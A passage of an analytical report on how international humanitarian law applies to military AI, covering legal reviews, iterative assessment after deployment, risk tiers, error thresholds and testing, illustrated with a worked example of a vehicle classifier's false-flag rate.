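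| Precautions | Interface design, mission planning, each attack | Manage | Time per alert, how often reviewers catch errors, whether the stop control works | Designers fix the options; the officer chooses among them | Making the feasible checks, and cancelling if the facts change |
| Command responsibility | Fielding, training, use | Govern | Warnings and error reports that reached the commander, and the response | The commander | Stopping a use that the commander knows to be unlawful |
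| Investigation | Design of logs, then after a suspected violation | Govern and Manage | Video frame, model version, output, orders, the user's actions | Commanders, investigators and prosecutors | Keeping an honest record of the reasons for the attack |

The official who accepts the tool's residual risk makes none of the judgments in the last column, and usually signs off before anyone knows which lorry will be on which road.

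People take most precautions shortly before or during an attack, but the interface designers determine which ones are possible. Some of the preparation therefore has to start during design, because a commander cannot add missing features at the time of an attack. The ICRC holds that designers must let the user of an autonomous weapon monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon without these controls needs an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

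The duty to investigate also has to be considered at the design stage, because investigators can examine a system's logs after a strike only if developers built it to keep them. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a research paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, suggests design standards under which military AI would log every input with its output, much like an airliner's flight recorder.

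Risk management before deployment can cover only part of the proportionality assessment. Testers can measure how well a program counts the people in a building, but engineers cannot set the military advantage of a strike in advance, because it depends on the state of the war that day and on how the strike relates to others. In an ICRC example, loitering weapons attack radars as part of an assault on an enemy's whole air-defence system, so the attacker may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the wider attack. Without such a connection, the attacker must assess each strike separately. A fixed table of radars' military value would therefore be inadequate.

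### A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate

In a hypothetical example, a district contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. The video tool's classifier finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It classifies about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, but only 45 of the roughly 92 it flags, or 49 per cent, are military.

A program that never flagged anything would also be 95 per cent accurate here, since 950 of the vehicles are civilian. Accuracy counts all the farm lorries that the tool correctly ignored, and the officer never has to decide about those. The officer needs to know what share of the flags are military:

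share = (m × d) / (m × d + c × f)

Here *m* and *c* are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false flags. The calculation may be easier to follow in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is military are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one (90 per cent against 5), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. They become 18 to 19, which means a flagged vehicle is still slightly more likely to be civilian than military.

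If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the odds that a given vehicle is military are 1 to 4 before it is flagged and 18 to 4 afterwards. In that case, 82 per cent of the flagged vehicles are military, even though the software is unchanged.

Suppose there are again 50 military vehicles, and an analyst checks every flag and keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones. If the analyst rejects 80 per cent of the false flags, 82 per cent of the remaining flags are military vehicles. That share falls to 60 per cent if the analyst rejects only 40 per cent of the false flags. The figures below are averages, so they include fractions of a lorry.

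| | Military vehicles still flagged | Civilian vehicles still flagged | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 military, no reviewer | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 200 military, no reviewer | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 50 military, reviewer rejects 80% of false flags | 42.8 | 9.5 | 82% |
| 50 military, reviewer rejects 40% of false flags | 42.8 | 28.5 | 60% |

Two of these cases have the same military share, but 40 civilian vehicles remain on the list in the case with 200 military vehicles and no reviewer, compared with fewer than ten in the case with a good reviewer. A force that tracked only the percentage would miss this difference in the danger to civilians.

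For verification, the example shows that the force has to measure how many false flags its analysts reject, because having a human check every flag doesn't by itself show that the checks work. It can do this by inserting known false flags into exercises that give analysts the footage, workload and time per box they will really have. It should use false flags that the classifier actually produced, because a lorry that the classifier misidentified may well fool a person looking at the same picture. A different camera angle or another source of intelligence is likely to help more than a second look at the same frame.

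The example also shows why a reviewer or risk owner should write into an approval the kind of area, the share of military traffic that the testers assumed, the minimum time per box and the rejection rate that analysts must achieve. "Approved at 95 per cent accuracy" sets no useful limit. If civilians flee along the road and only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, about 15 per cent of the flags are correct, and even the good reviewer raises this only to 46 per cent. An approval based on the district with 200 military vehicles should therefore not cover that road.

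None of these conditions settles whether a particular lorry is a lawful target, or whether any error rate could be acceptable.

A force should also review the tool again when the traffic changes, even if the code has not. The number of flags per 1,000 vehicles is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. In the example, it falls from 220 to about 92 when the military share of the traffic drops from 20 to 5 per cent. The fall could also mean that the enemy has learned to hide its vehicles, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof that the traffic has changed. New analysts, or a cut in the time spent on each box from two minutes to thirty seconds, would also justify new measurements.

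### What a framework may not delegate

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC places the legal duties on the people who use a system, not on the software. Machines may carry out technical tasks, such as finding vehicles or estimating blast damage, but people must determine whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC adds that they must also judge whether the machine's work is good enough for that particular attack.

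On this view, a framework could not classify every vehicle scoring above 0.9 as a military objective. It also could not treat a weapon's approval as a finding that its next strike is lawful, or hold the software responsible for a mistake. It could still require a minimum score before an analyst sees a flag, as long as the score did not replace the analyst's judgment. A person who approved attacks solely on the software's output would be a "human rubber stamp", in the ICRC's phrase.

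This raises a difficulty for autonomous weapons, because nobody judges the target just before the strike. The ICRC proposes treating each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about where an attack begins and ends. Under this approach, the user must judge at activation whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC does not conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful.

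That test is very demanding. Suppose engineers put the classifier from the example into a munition that strikes whatever it flags. With 50 military vehicles among 1,000, the user would have to expect dozens of civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The ICRC would consider it an indiscriminate attack to activate the munition there. The ICRC argues that a user can make such a judgment only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It recommends restricting these weapons to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with caps on the area, duration and number of strikes. It also recommends banning their use against people entirely.

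Most of these limits are familiar risk controls. Shortening a mission, for example, makes a malfunction less likely. It also serves a legal purpose, because the commander's information is more likely to still be true when the weapon strikes. The ICRC reports that forces are already fairly cautious, generally using autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene.

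### Why one review is not enough

Many states already review a weapon at several points between study and adoption. Reviews of a shell can reasonably end at adoption, but software often keeps changing afterwards. In the extreme case, a model continues to learn in the field, and some researchers warn that its review could be out of date as soon as it is used. Kwik finds that worry often overstated, because adjusting individual weights (the internal numbers set during training) does not fundamentally alter a model's behaviour. However, many small adjustments can add up, and it is hard to say which of them should trigger a new review.

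Most rules on repeat reviews call for one when something changes. According to Kwik, Australia reviews adaptations and modifications of existing weapons, and the United Kingdom reviews changes in a system's use or capability. The American weapons directive also covers changes in the surroundings and in expected enemy countermeasures. Kwik calls all of these *factual* changes and contrasts them with *epistemic* ones, in which the software and its surroundings stay the same but people learn something new about them.

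Two invented cases show the difference. In one, several platoons use the same model of autonomous drone in a region for a month. The drones kill a number of civilians because they misidentify people wearing a traditional clothing pattern when it is seen from a certain angle. The testers had included local clothing but not that angle. In the other, officers under pressure write hurried requests to a targeting assistant built on a language model. The urgent wording leads the model to favour speed over accuracy. Nobody notices until a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians.

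The criticism is that the deaths continued for a month. Neither system changed during that time, so most rules requiring a repeat review would not have applied. Kwik also assumes that the reviewers and officers had met all their legal obligations, and that many people would dismiss the deaths as accidents.

Kwik proposes a procedure called Iterative Assessment, which has two mechanisms. Under *Iterative Review*, lawyers treat every approval as provisional. They keep collecting data after adoption without waiting for complaints, and they can change an approval quickly. They might prohibit the drone's use in regions where people wear that kind of clothing. They might withdraw approval of the targeting assistant, since a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or desperation.

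Lawyers would probably need more than a month to do this, so *Iterative Assessment in Deployment* has the units themselves look for civilian harm after each use and share reports with neighbouring units as well as headquarters. A platoon may put a single misidentification down to bad luck, but may see a pattern after comparing notes with five others.

Commanders then have to act on the pattern, and more than one response can be reasonable. They might ground the drone, fly it only after extra surveillance shows that no local civilians are in the area, or use it only to intercept counterattacks in places without civilians. Kwik would not accept flying it whenever nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothing, because the reports show only that the drone misidentifies local people. It is still a guess that the clothing causes the errors, so the commander should adopt the broadest plausible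 explanation until technicians find the cause.

In the vehicle example, the force may have approved the tool because analysts rejected 80 per cent of false flags in exercises. If they reject only 40 per cent in the field, the true share of military vehicles is 60 per cent instead of 82. The force will find this out only if someone later checks what the struck or flagged vehicles were.

There are several objections to the proposal, and Kwik concedes most of them:

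- *It is not yet law.* The wording of Article 36 does not easily support a duty to keep reviewing after adoption, and the customary rule supports it even less.
- *It takes people and equipment.* A drone that returns to look for civilian casualties is unavailable for the next mission. Poorer states may not manage continuous monitoring at all.
- *The data are often bad.* Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American after-action assessments lacked resources and produced incomplete data. Most such assessments also concentrate on whether the strike achieved its military aim.
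- *The first victims get no protection.* The procedure aims to prevent the second accident.

Built-in logging would reduce the burden, and states could require manufacturers to supply it. Kwik notes, however, that a commander who did not know of a risk lacks the state of mind required for criminal liability, even if the risk was technically knowable. A force could therefore shield its commanders from liability by collecting no reports. The paper assumes good faith, so it does not address this incentive. It also reports no trial of the procedure in a real force, so we don't know how many repeat accidents the procedure would prevent. Still, the paper argues persuasively that once reports show a tool misidentifies civilians, a commander who keeps using it in the same way can no longer call further deaths from that error unforeseeable.

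### Whether decision-support systems need a weapons review

The national rules described earlier leave it unclear whether software like the video tool, which only informs a strike, has to be reviewed. American and Australian policy focuses on weapons and weapon systems, while Britain also reviews means and methods of warfare, a phrase that some lawyers interpret more broadly than others. Kwik assumes that software of this kind needs review and doesn't try to settle the doctrinal question.

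The ICRC considers a review mandatory when the software is part of a weapon system or part of the process by which forces expect to use one. The video tool would seem to need a review if the unit's procedure leads from a box on the screen to an analyst and then to a strike. For all other systems that inform decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC recommends that states at least consider a similar review as a matter of policy or good practice.

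Under its approach, the lawyers would also examine how people behave when using the software, including any tendency to trust it too much, and would update the review when a force uses the tool in a new way. A purely technical inspection of the classifier would not show whether an analyst rejects 80 per cent of false flags or 40 per cent.

A tool can gain new uses without anyone deciding on them, and a state that decided at purchase that the tool was only for analysis may never revisit that decision. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, an American programme that began as a video-analysis tool. Operators experimented with it and eventually repurposed it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a fresh review.

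However, a review may matter less than this debate suggests. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems used in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. They are mainly concerned with how forces use such tools during targeting, where the number and speed of recommendations can overwhelm the checks. If a lawyer had approved the software on the assumption that forces would carefully verify its recommendations, that approval would not have covered the way they used it.

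The ICRC's recommendations for use are therefore at least as important as the review. It recommends that users not rely on the software as their only source for a legal assessment, and that they compare its output with all other intelligence reasonably available. Forces should deliberately slow down at certain points, which soldiers call tactical patience. They should also review how the tool performed after use. If problems appear, they should suspend it until developers have modified and retested it and lawyers have reviewed it again. Developers should also retest it when results in the field fall short of expectations, which would cover Kwik's cases even though the software had not changed.

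The ICRC is also concerned about tools whose output feeds into other tools. Suppose a second program ranks the video tool's flags by military value and treats each flag as a confirmed military vehicle. If no one reviews the flags first, the ranking will include about 47 civilian vehicles, and the officer who receives it will have no indication that the flags were uncertain.

A government that reads Article 36 narrowly can still adopt nearly all of these checks as policy, but officials can waive a policy, and some of the policies described earlier had generous waivers. The broader reading seems better for a tool that helps choose targets, because a state gains little from carefully reviewing a missile if nobody reviews the tool that helped select its target.

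### Building the law into development

Assaad and Dorsey want legal work at four stages to avoid the late legal reviews described earlier. In *planning*, the team identifies its legal obligations. In *design*, it includes requirements for explaining and auditing the output. In *development*, it tests the system against the law as well as the technical specification. In *deployment*, it trains operators in their legal accountability as well as the controls. States should make suppliers demonstrate compliance before buying from them.

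Much of this resembles JSP 936 and the Responsible AI Toolkit, but it starts with the law instead of principles such as fairness or reliability. A team can decide how far to pursue each principle, but the law includes some requirements that the team may not trade away. Assaad and Dorsey want states to test industry's claims about "responsible AI" against legal obligations, and to reject systems that cannot support lawful use. They admit that their approach is limited because developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into a system's architecture, and doing so may not be technically possible.

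In the doctoral thesis *Combat Code Compliance* (University of Essex), Afina (2024) looks for a legal basis for this early work in *due diligence*, a standard for judging how hard a state tried to prevent harm. Afina's model is a 2007 judgment of the International Court of Justice on genocide in Bosnia. The court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but is not required to succeed in every circumstance.

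The standard suits bias in training data, because no developer can remove all such bias. Afina argues that the duty to take precautions can apply before deployment, and suggests audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. Ideally, armed forces would repeat both for each new theatre, since a bias that is harmless in one country may be dangerous in another. A state that buys a system from abroad would need protective measures throughout the purchase, from the call for tenders to the final tests. This gives governments a reason to supervise private developers, whom international law does not bind directly.

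Due diligence is relevant even to a prohibition, because states take active steps to keep to one, for example by choosing more precise weapons for a crowded city. Afina makes this point in reply to the objection that a state complies with the ban on attacking civilians by not attacking them, whatever effort it made to comply. Afina also recognises the danger that a government could use its audits to excuse an attack that the law forbids outright, which the thesis calls "compliance-washing". Due diligence is therefore useful for judging a state's preparation, but neither it nor a completed risk register can excuse a deliberate attack on civilians.

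*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards building legal limits into the AI system itself. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, from November 2026, starts with a registry that ties each AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. In a military version, planners write a mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can check. A component called the *legal interlock* tests each action against those rules before the system takes it, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a named person.

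Their fictional example is a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. A dedicated chip stores the drone's rules and blocks any manoeuvre that would break them, even when the radio link drops. The mission's authority also expires at limits the planners set in advance. For some uses of force, the plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

This would help with several of the six duties. Limits on area and time would help with precautions, and the record of orders and approvals would help investigators. The registry also stores the state of the model that the lawyers reviewed, so the system could lose its authority to act after an unauthorised update. That addresses the factual changes Kwik describes. It would not catch the drone that misreads clothing, because that drone's model has not changed since the lawyers approved it.

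The interlock can also fail to catch mistakes about distinction. If the plan permits strikes on military vehicles in a valley and the classifier labels a farm lorry as military, the proposed strike appears to fit the plan. Blycha and colleagues would have the system verify where its sensor data came from, but the classifier can still mislabel a genuine image. They accept that judgments of distinction and proportionality stay with the commander and the legal officer, and that the system would still need an Article 36 review.

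So far, their claims about prevention are based only on the system's design. They are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not yet published the results. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also concede that the architecture cannot make anyone think before approving an action. If an officer clicks "allow" without looking, the system will record the officer's name and carry out the action.

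## Risk tiers and acceptable-risk thresholds for military AI, 2024–2026

Few armed forces could give every program the reviews, logs and repeat tests described so far. A payroll tool needs less scrutiny than an armed drone, and since 2024 several writers have tried to work out how much each kind of system needs. Some divide military AI into risk tiers, and others look for a level of risk above which states should restrict or ban a weapon. Both groups have to explain how a tolerable level of risk is compatible with laws that forbid some attacks outright.

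### Shanahan's five levels

The best-known hierarchy is Jack Shanahan's, published in April 2024 in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*. Shanahan, a retired United States Air Force general, was the first director of Project Maven and of the Department of Defense's Joint AI Center. He found no formal risk management architecture for military AI in any country and started from the tiers of the EU AI Act, but he sorted systems first by whether they are weapons or support decisions.

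| Level | What belongs there | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Excessive risk | Weapons that the overwhelming number of states think nobody should use or even develop | AI that replaces human judgment in launching a nuclear weapon | A ban, temporary or permanent |
| 2. High risk | Permitted weapons that are less predictable, reliable or explainable | A fully autonomous lethal weapon with its sensors and decision-making on board | Rigorous TEVV of the model, the weapon and its networks, with the more stringent risk controls |
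| 3. Medium risk | Other permitted weapons | A fully autonomous weapon that can only defend | The same TEVV, with lighter risk controls |
| 4. Critical decision support | Software with a direct connection to warfighting | A generative model that plans attack options | Thorough TEVV, and an assessment of limitations and biases |
| 5. Non-critical decision support | Software with no such connection | A personnel or finance system | Enough TEVV for the task |

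Level 1 could also include lethal autonomous weapons that keep learning in use, choose targets unpredictably and allow no human intervention. Shanahan knew of no Level 1 system in service or under development. To place a weapon in one of the top three levels, assessors also consider whether it is part of a swarm, whether its effects are reversible and how destructive it is. At every level, a force must be able to use the system lawfully.

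The hierarchy grew out of a model by Ravi Panwar, a retired Indian general, which the two developed with others in unofficial international talks. In *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, Panwar describes weapons by five characteristics, such as autonomy and type of target, and reduces the 108 resulting combinations to ten classes. Panwar then tried the model on more than 25 existing weapons, rating Israel's Iron Dome air defence system and the remotely operated Bayraktar TB2 drone at Level 3 and the Turkish Kargu-2 attack drone at Level 2.

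The two versions differ on fully autonomous weapons that seek out people. Panwar would ban them, while Shanahan does not list them at Level 1 and would normally place lethal autonomous weapons at Level 2 or 3.

The video tool described earlier would be at Level 4, where Shanahan thinks risk tolerance might be higher than for weapons. A higher tolerance is hard to defend for software that helps choose targets, because a farm lorry that the software wrongly marks can be destroyed just like one that a missile selects on its own. Panwar assigns the lower level because a person always reviews the software's output before a strike, but this protects civilians only if that person catches the errors. Panwar suggests requiring Level 4 systems to explain their output, and concedes that the techniques for this are immature. The "high-impact" category in National Security Memorandum 25 seems a better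 fit, because it depended on how heavily a decision relied on the AI.

### A risk matrix adapted from climate science

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), start with the circumstances in which a force uses a weapon. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It breaks risk down into four *determinants*, which for a munition searching a valley for missile launchers might look like this:

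- *Hazard* is the source of possible harm, such as a classifier that confuses lorries with launchers, or a warhead with a wide blast.
- *Exposure* is who and what the hazard can reach, including villagers, nearby troops and a power station.
- *Vulnerability* is what makes them easier to harm. Some villagers may be too poor or too ill to leave.
- *Response* is whatever reduces the risk, from a remote stop control to outside audits and rules on liability.

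Each determinant has several *drivers*, which interact. Independent drivers can add up, make the risk worse in combination, or set off other drivers. For example, if the enemy jams the munition's data link, the crew can no longer stop it, and it may still be searching when farmers drive home in the evening.

The risk also depends on problems outside the weapon and its surroundings, such as coalition partners who may follow different rules or political pressure that may cut testing short. Regulation brings risks too, because an overly strict rule could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

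Assessors then combine the severity of the harm with its likelihood. All four determinants affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical grid:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
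| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Suppose the munition carries the classifier from the earlier worked example and strikes whatever the classifier flags. Where a fifth of the vehicles are military, about 18 per cent of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. The grid rates this risk as negligible if killing a driver counts as "serious", while *MIL-STD-882E* would rate it at least medium.

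The rating also depends on what the percentage measures, which the grid does not specify. The 18 per cent figure is for one strike. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one strike hits a civilian vehicle is 33 per cent for two strikes and 87 per cent for ten. The same munition used on the same road is therefore rated a negligible risk for one strike, a high risk for two and an extreme risk for ten.

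Blanchard and colleagues warn that people assign likelihood and severity subjectively, and they do not offer the grid as a finished tool. To partly address this subjectivity, they propose grading the evidence as strong, medium or weak. An estimate in the lowest band based on weak evidence can then count the same as a well-supported estimate in the next band up. If the 18 per cent figure came from trials in another country, this adjustment could move the munition from negligible to high. The adjustment would help, but a usable grid would also need much narrower bands at the low end, where error rates of 1 and 19 per cent currently get the same rating.

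### A formula for risk appetite

A rating does not settle whether anyone should accept the risk. Blanchard and colleagues also want to know the *risk appetite* of the community concerned, by which they mean the international community, including armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They infer its values from sources such as the law of armed conflict and just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight. They then weigh those values against the interest in using the weapon, with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

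weight = (*I* × *A*) / (*C* × *B*)

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is the concrete importance of the competing interest, such as national security. *A* and *B* are the values the community places on the principle and the interest in the abstract. A higher result favours protecting the principle, so the community will accept less risk from the weapon. The outcome for a particular weapon could range from a ban to a voluntary code of conduct.

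Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers, partly because any numbers could look arbitrary, and leave the decision to a legitimate forum of the interested parties. Invented numbers still show how the formula behaves. If *A* and *B* are equal, the interference is 4 and the military need is 2, the result is 2, which favours distinction. If the war goes badly and the need rises to 16, the result drops to 0.25, which favours the weapon even though the munition is no better at recognising lorries.

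### Sorting systems by how they behave

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, think that labels such as "fully autonomous" are a poor basis for oversight. A loitering munition can switch between needing a person's approval and attacking on its own. A program that only advises commanders can still shape decisions to kill. They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets both of these criteria:

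1. The system needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, or getting worse after deployment or in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. At least one function that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions on lethal force, or to advice on them, with some degree of autonomy. Human oversight does not exempt the system.

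The video tool would probably meet both criteria, so it would get the same kind of attention as an armed drone. The Israeli Harpy, a 1980s munition that homes in on radar signals, would not, because it tracks its targets in a simple and predictable way. The criteria are a sensible way to find problems that come from machine learning, but they are not a full test of danger to civilians, because some weapons without machine learning, such as landmines, cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

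The criteria are based on behaviour because a developer's intentions are a poor predictor of where a model will fail. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers tune it to do well in those trials, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them, and neither a label nor a statement of purpose would reveal the decline.

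The proposal would hold systems that meet the criteria to shared validation standards, with tests in changed environments and records of failures. A voluntary group of states would keep the standards up to date, and each government would test its own weapons to avoid revealing secrets. The proposal puts real-world performance ahead of interpretability. It would also ban outright AI that makes nuclear launch decisions and "AI generals" that issue orders to human soldiers. It does not specify how well a system must perform to pass, so somebody would still have to choose a threshold.

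### Whether unlawful killing can be a tolerable risk

Alexy's formula illustrates a serious objection to any such threshold. The formula weighs distinction against national security, so a pressing enough military need could justify a weapon that often attacks civilians. In *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?*, Koch and Keisinger raise a similar worry about a planned European combat aircraft system. Engineers could let a weapon attack only when the probability that its target is a combatant exceeds a set figure, but Koch and Keisinger warn that such a figure might imply that attacking two civilians in every 100 attacks is acceptable.

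This criticism of the formula seems right. Alexy treats legal principles as goals to achieve as far as circumstances allow, but the ban on directing attacks at civilians has no exceptions for urgent need. Proportionality does involve weighing, and Blanchard and colleagues note that it resembles the formula in this respect. But something as general as strategic deterrence would not count as the concrete and direct advantage of an attack. They add that the formula never eliminates a principle entirely, though that does little to reassure if a force can keep the principle and still override it.

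Thresholds in general are easier to defend because the law also accepts imperfection, judging attackers by what was reasonable and feasible at the time. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions for language models based on military doctrine, includes a question about an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer allows the attack, subject to proportionality and precautions. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons hold them to a stricter standard than the principle of distinction sets.

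A single civilian death does not prove that a weapon is unlawful, but meeting an error-rate threshold is not enough to make its use lawful. If a ministry accepts a 5 per cent rate of wrong strikes and a munition achieves 4 per cent, the duty to take feasible precautions still applies to each strike. The British safety principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" is closer to this duty than a fixed figure would be. An officer's honest mistake about one lorry also differs from a ministry's decision to field a munition knowing that 18 per cent of its strikes will hit civilian vehicles.

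Another defence is that every weapon has an error rate. Shells miss and guidance systems fail, and Shanahan writes that "there are no risk-free weapon systems". This is true. A rule against all error would ban artillery as well as AI. It could also keep an old weapon in service when a new one would kill fewer civilians.

A shell that misses was normally aimed at something military, while a classifier that mistakes a lorry for a launcher sends the weapon accurately to a civilian. Averages can also hide who gets hurt. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from self-driving car safety to defence systems. It uses the term "risk subsidy" for a system that reduces harm overall but behaves unacceptably in particular conditions, and proposes comparing benefit and collateral damage within the same scenario, which would expose such behaviour. It also excludes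 the harm a weapon is meant to do from ordinary risk management and leaves it to military decisions and the laws of war. A strike on a misidentified lorry is hard to classify this way, because the crew meant to destroy the vehicle but was wrong about what it was.

The most promising reply is that thresholds can supplement prohibitions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines treat some risks as intolerable however well anyone manages them. Shanahan's hierarchy combines thresholds with prohibitions by banning the top level and requiring lawful use throughout. The idea of a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, which is under discussion in Geneva, also combines them.

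The reply works well for AI that launches nuclear weapons, because a state can recognise such a system before it is used, but less well for the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Khachatryan describes the law as prohibiting force that cannot be "reliably confined to military objectives", and somebody has to decide how reliable is enough. Blanchard and colleagues make the same point about the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, since predictability is a matter of degree. In these cases the prohibition needs its own threshold, and adding another on top does not supply it.

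A force can safely use an error threshold to reject a weapon, since declining to field a munition breaks no rule on attacks, but it cannot use a threshold to approve a strike. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) suggests that even strictly lawful use of autonomous weapons could conflict with the law's humanitarian ethos.

### Whose tolerance counts

Braun and colleagues note that the people a weapon puts at risk may not be the ones who accept its residual risk. Their example is a missile battery that protects a city. Its debris may fall on residents, but the battery also makes them safer from air attack, and they can complain to their own government. A driver in another country under a munition searching for targets may get none of the protection and has no vote.

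Military practice can make this worse. Shanahan describes commanders assessing "risk to mission" and "risk to force" before they deploy a weapon. The second covers American personnel and allied forces, and neither term names foreign civilians. Lawyers advise the commanders, so civilians are still considered, but as a legal limit on the decision rather than as people whose own tolerance for risk matters.

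Panwar's model also assigns a lower risk to purely defensive weapons, partly because a force would mostly use them over its own territory, where Panwar expects little unintended harm to civilians. The falling debris in Braun and colleagues' example casts doubt on that expectation. A state may have more incentive to be careful above its own citizens, but that does not make the debris less dangerous.

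Blanchard and colleagues count poverty, disability and the inability to flee as part of the risk, and they want the international community to decide how much risk is tolerable. But they admit that it is difficult to say who belongs to that community, and their forum would probably consist mostly of governments and organisations. The people most at risk from the munition might have no representative there, especially if their government is weak or is the enemy.

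International environmental law may help, since it already deals with dangers that one state creates for people in another. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, in *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016), argue that states could consider its principles in weapons reviews under Article 36. More simply, a ministry could ask whether it would accept the same error rate over its own towns. This would not give foreign civilians a say, but it would reveal whether the threshold depends on their being foreign. Their legal protection does not depend on how much risk anyone will tolerate, so a ministry has good reason to apply the legal limits before deciding how much risk to accept.

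### Describing a system into a lower tier

If a higher tier requires more tests and signatures, developers have a reason to describe their product so that it falls into a lower one. A supplier could call the video tool "traffic analytics" and argue for Level 5. In civilian regulation, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites criticism that providers largely certify their own systems under the EU AI Act and that industry lobbying won broad exceptions to its high-risk category.

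In 2017, British military doctrine defined autonomous systems as ones that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the UK Ministry of Defence could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) think the definition was unhelpful and apparently designed to let the ministry reject such weapons publicly. The ministry replaced the definition with a less strict one in 2022.

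Autonomy is particularly easy to misdescribe. Panwar admits that outsiders may be unable to observe it and that a user can often switch it on or off in software, so only the developer or user would know a weapon's real level. For example, Panwar puts the Kargu-2 at Level 2, after setting aside disputed reports that it can recognise faces. If it had that ability, which an inspector could not detect by looking at the airframe, it would move to Level 1 and Panwar would ban it.

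Panwar expects responsible armed forces to regulate themselves, partly because no commander wants an unpredictable weapon. This is a fair point about weapons that malfunction, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that works well for its owner while harming bystanders.

The behaviour-based criteria make relabelling harder, because calling the video tool "analytics" would not change its errors or its role in a strike. But a developer could argue that the neural network is not necessary to the system, or choose tests that the system is likely to pass. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the tier. Tier systems could also classify a weapon by the most autonomous mode its software allows, an approach borrowed from Directive 3000.09's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

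## What tests, experiments and wartime use show

Anyone who assigns a system to a risk tier or signs off on its residual risk needs evidence of how well it works. Engineers can produce much of that evidence before a war, but they have far more trouble predicting how the system will perform where the force has not yet fought, or how tired people will use it there.

### How testers measure an AI system

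The four parts of TEVV overlap in practice. Testing means running the system and recording what it does, and evaluation means judging whether the results are good enough. Verification checks the system against its specification, while validation checks whether the system meets users' needs in realistic conditions. The video tool described earlier could find the required share of lorries and so pass verification, but fail validation because its boxes appear too late for an analyst to act on them.

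Much of the testing of machine-learning models is sampling. Testers run the model on labelled footage that the developers have not used and count the errors. If the model makes no errors in 299 independent cases, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent, because a model with a 1 per cent error rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05).

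Testers can manage that many cases, but the number grows quickly. They need 60 such sets, or nearly 18,000 cases, to support the same statement separately for every combination of five vehicle types, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of light. Video frames of the same lorry do not count as separate cases, since a model that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. They add that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in a neural network's output, and that usually no formal theory guarantees its behaviour between the tested cases.

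The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. In a new theatre, the lorries may be different models, the dust may be a different colour and the drones may have to fly higher to avoid missiles. Performance can also drift without any change to the software, for example because sand has scratched the camera lens.

Testers would ideally repeat the count in the new theatre, but they need to know the right answer for each case, and they cannot inspect a lorry in enemy territory to see what it carries. They can film their own vehicles on similar ground, generate artificial images or have a red team try to fool the model, but each method depends on a guess about what the enemy will do. New test methods, which the White House ordered in June 2026, might make better use of limited data, but they cannot supply footage from a future war.

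### Building an assurance case

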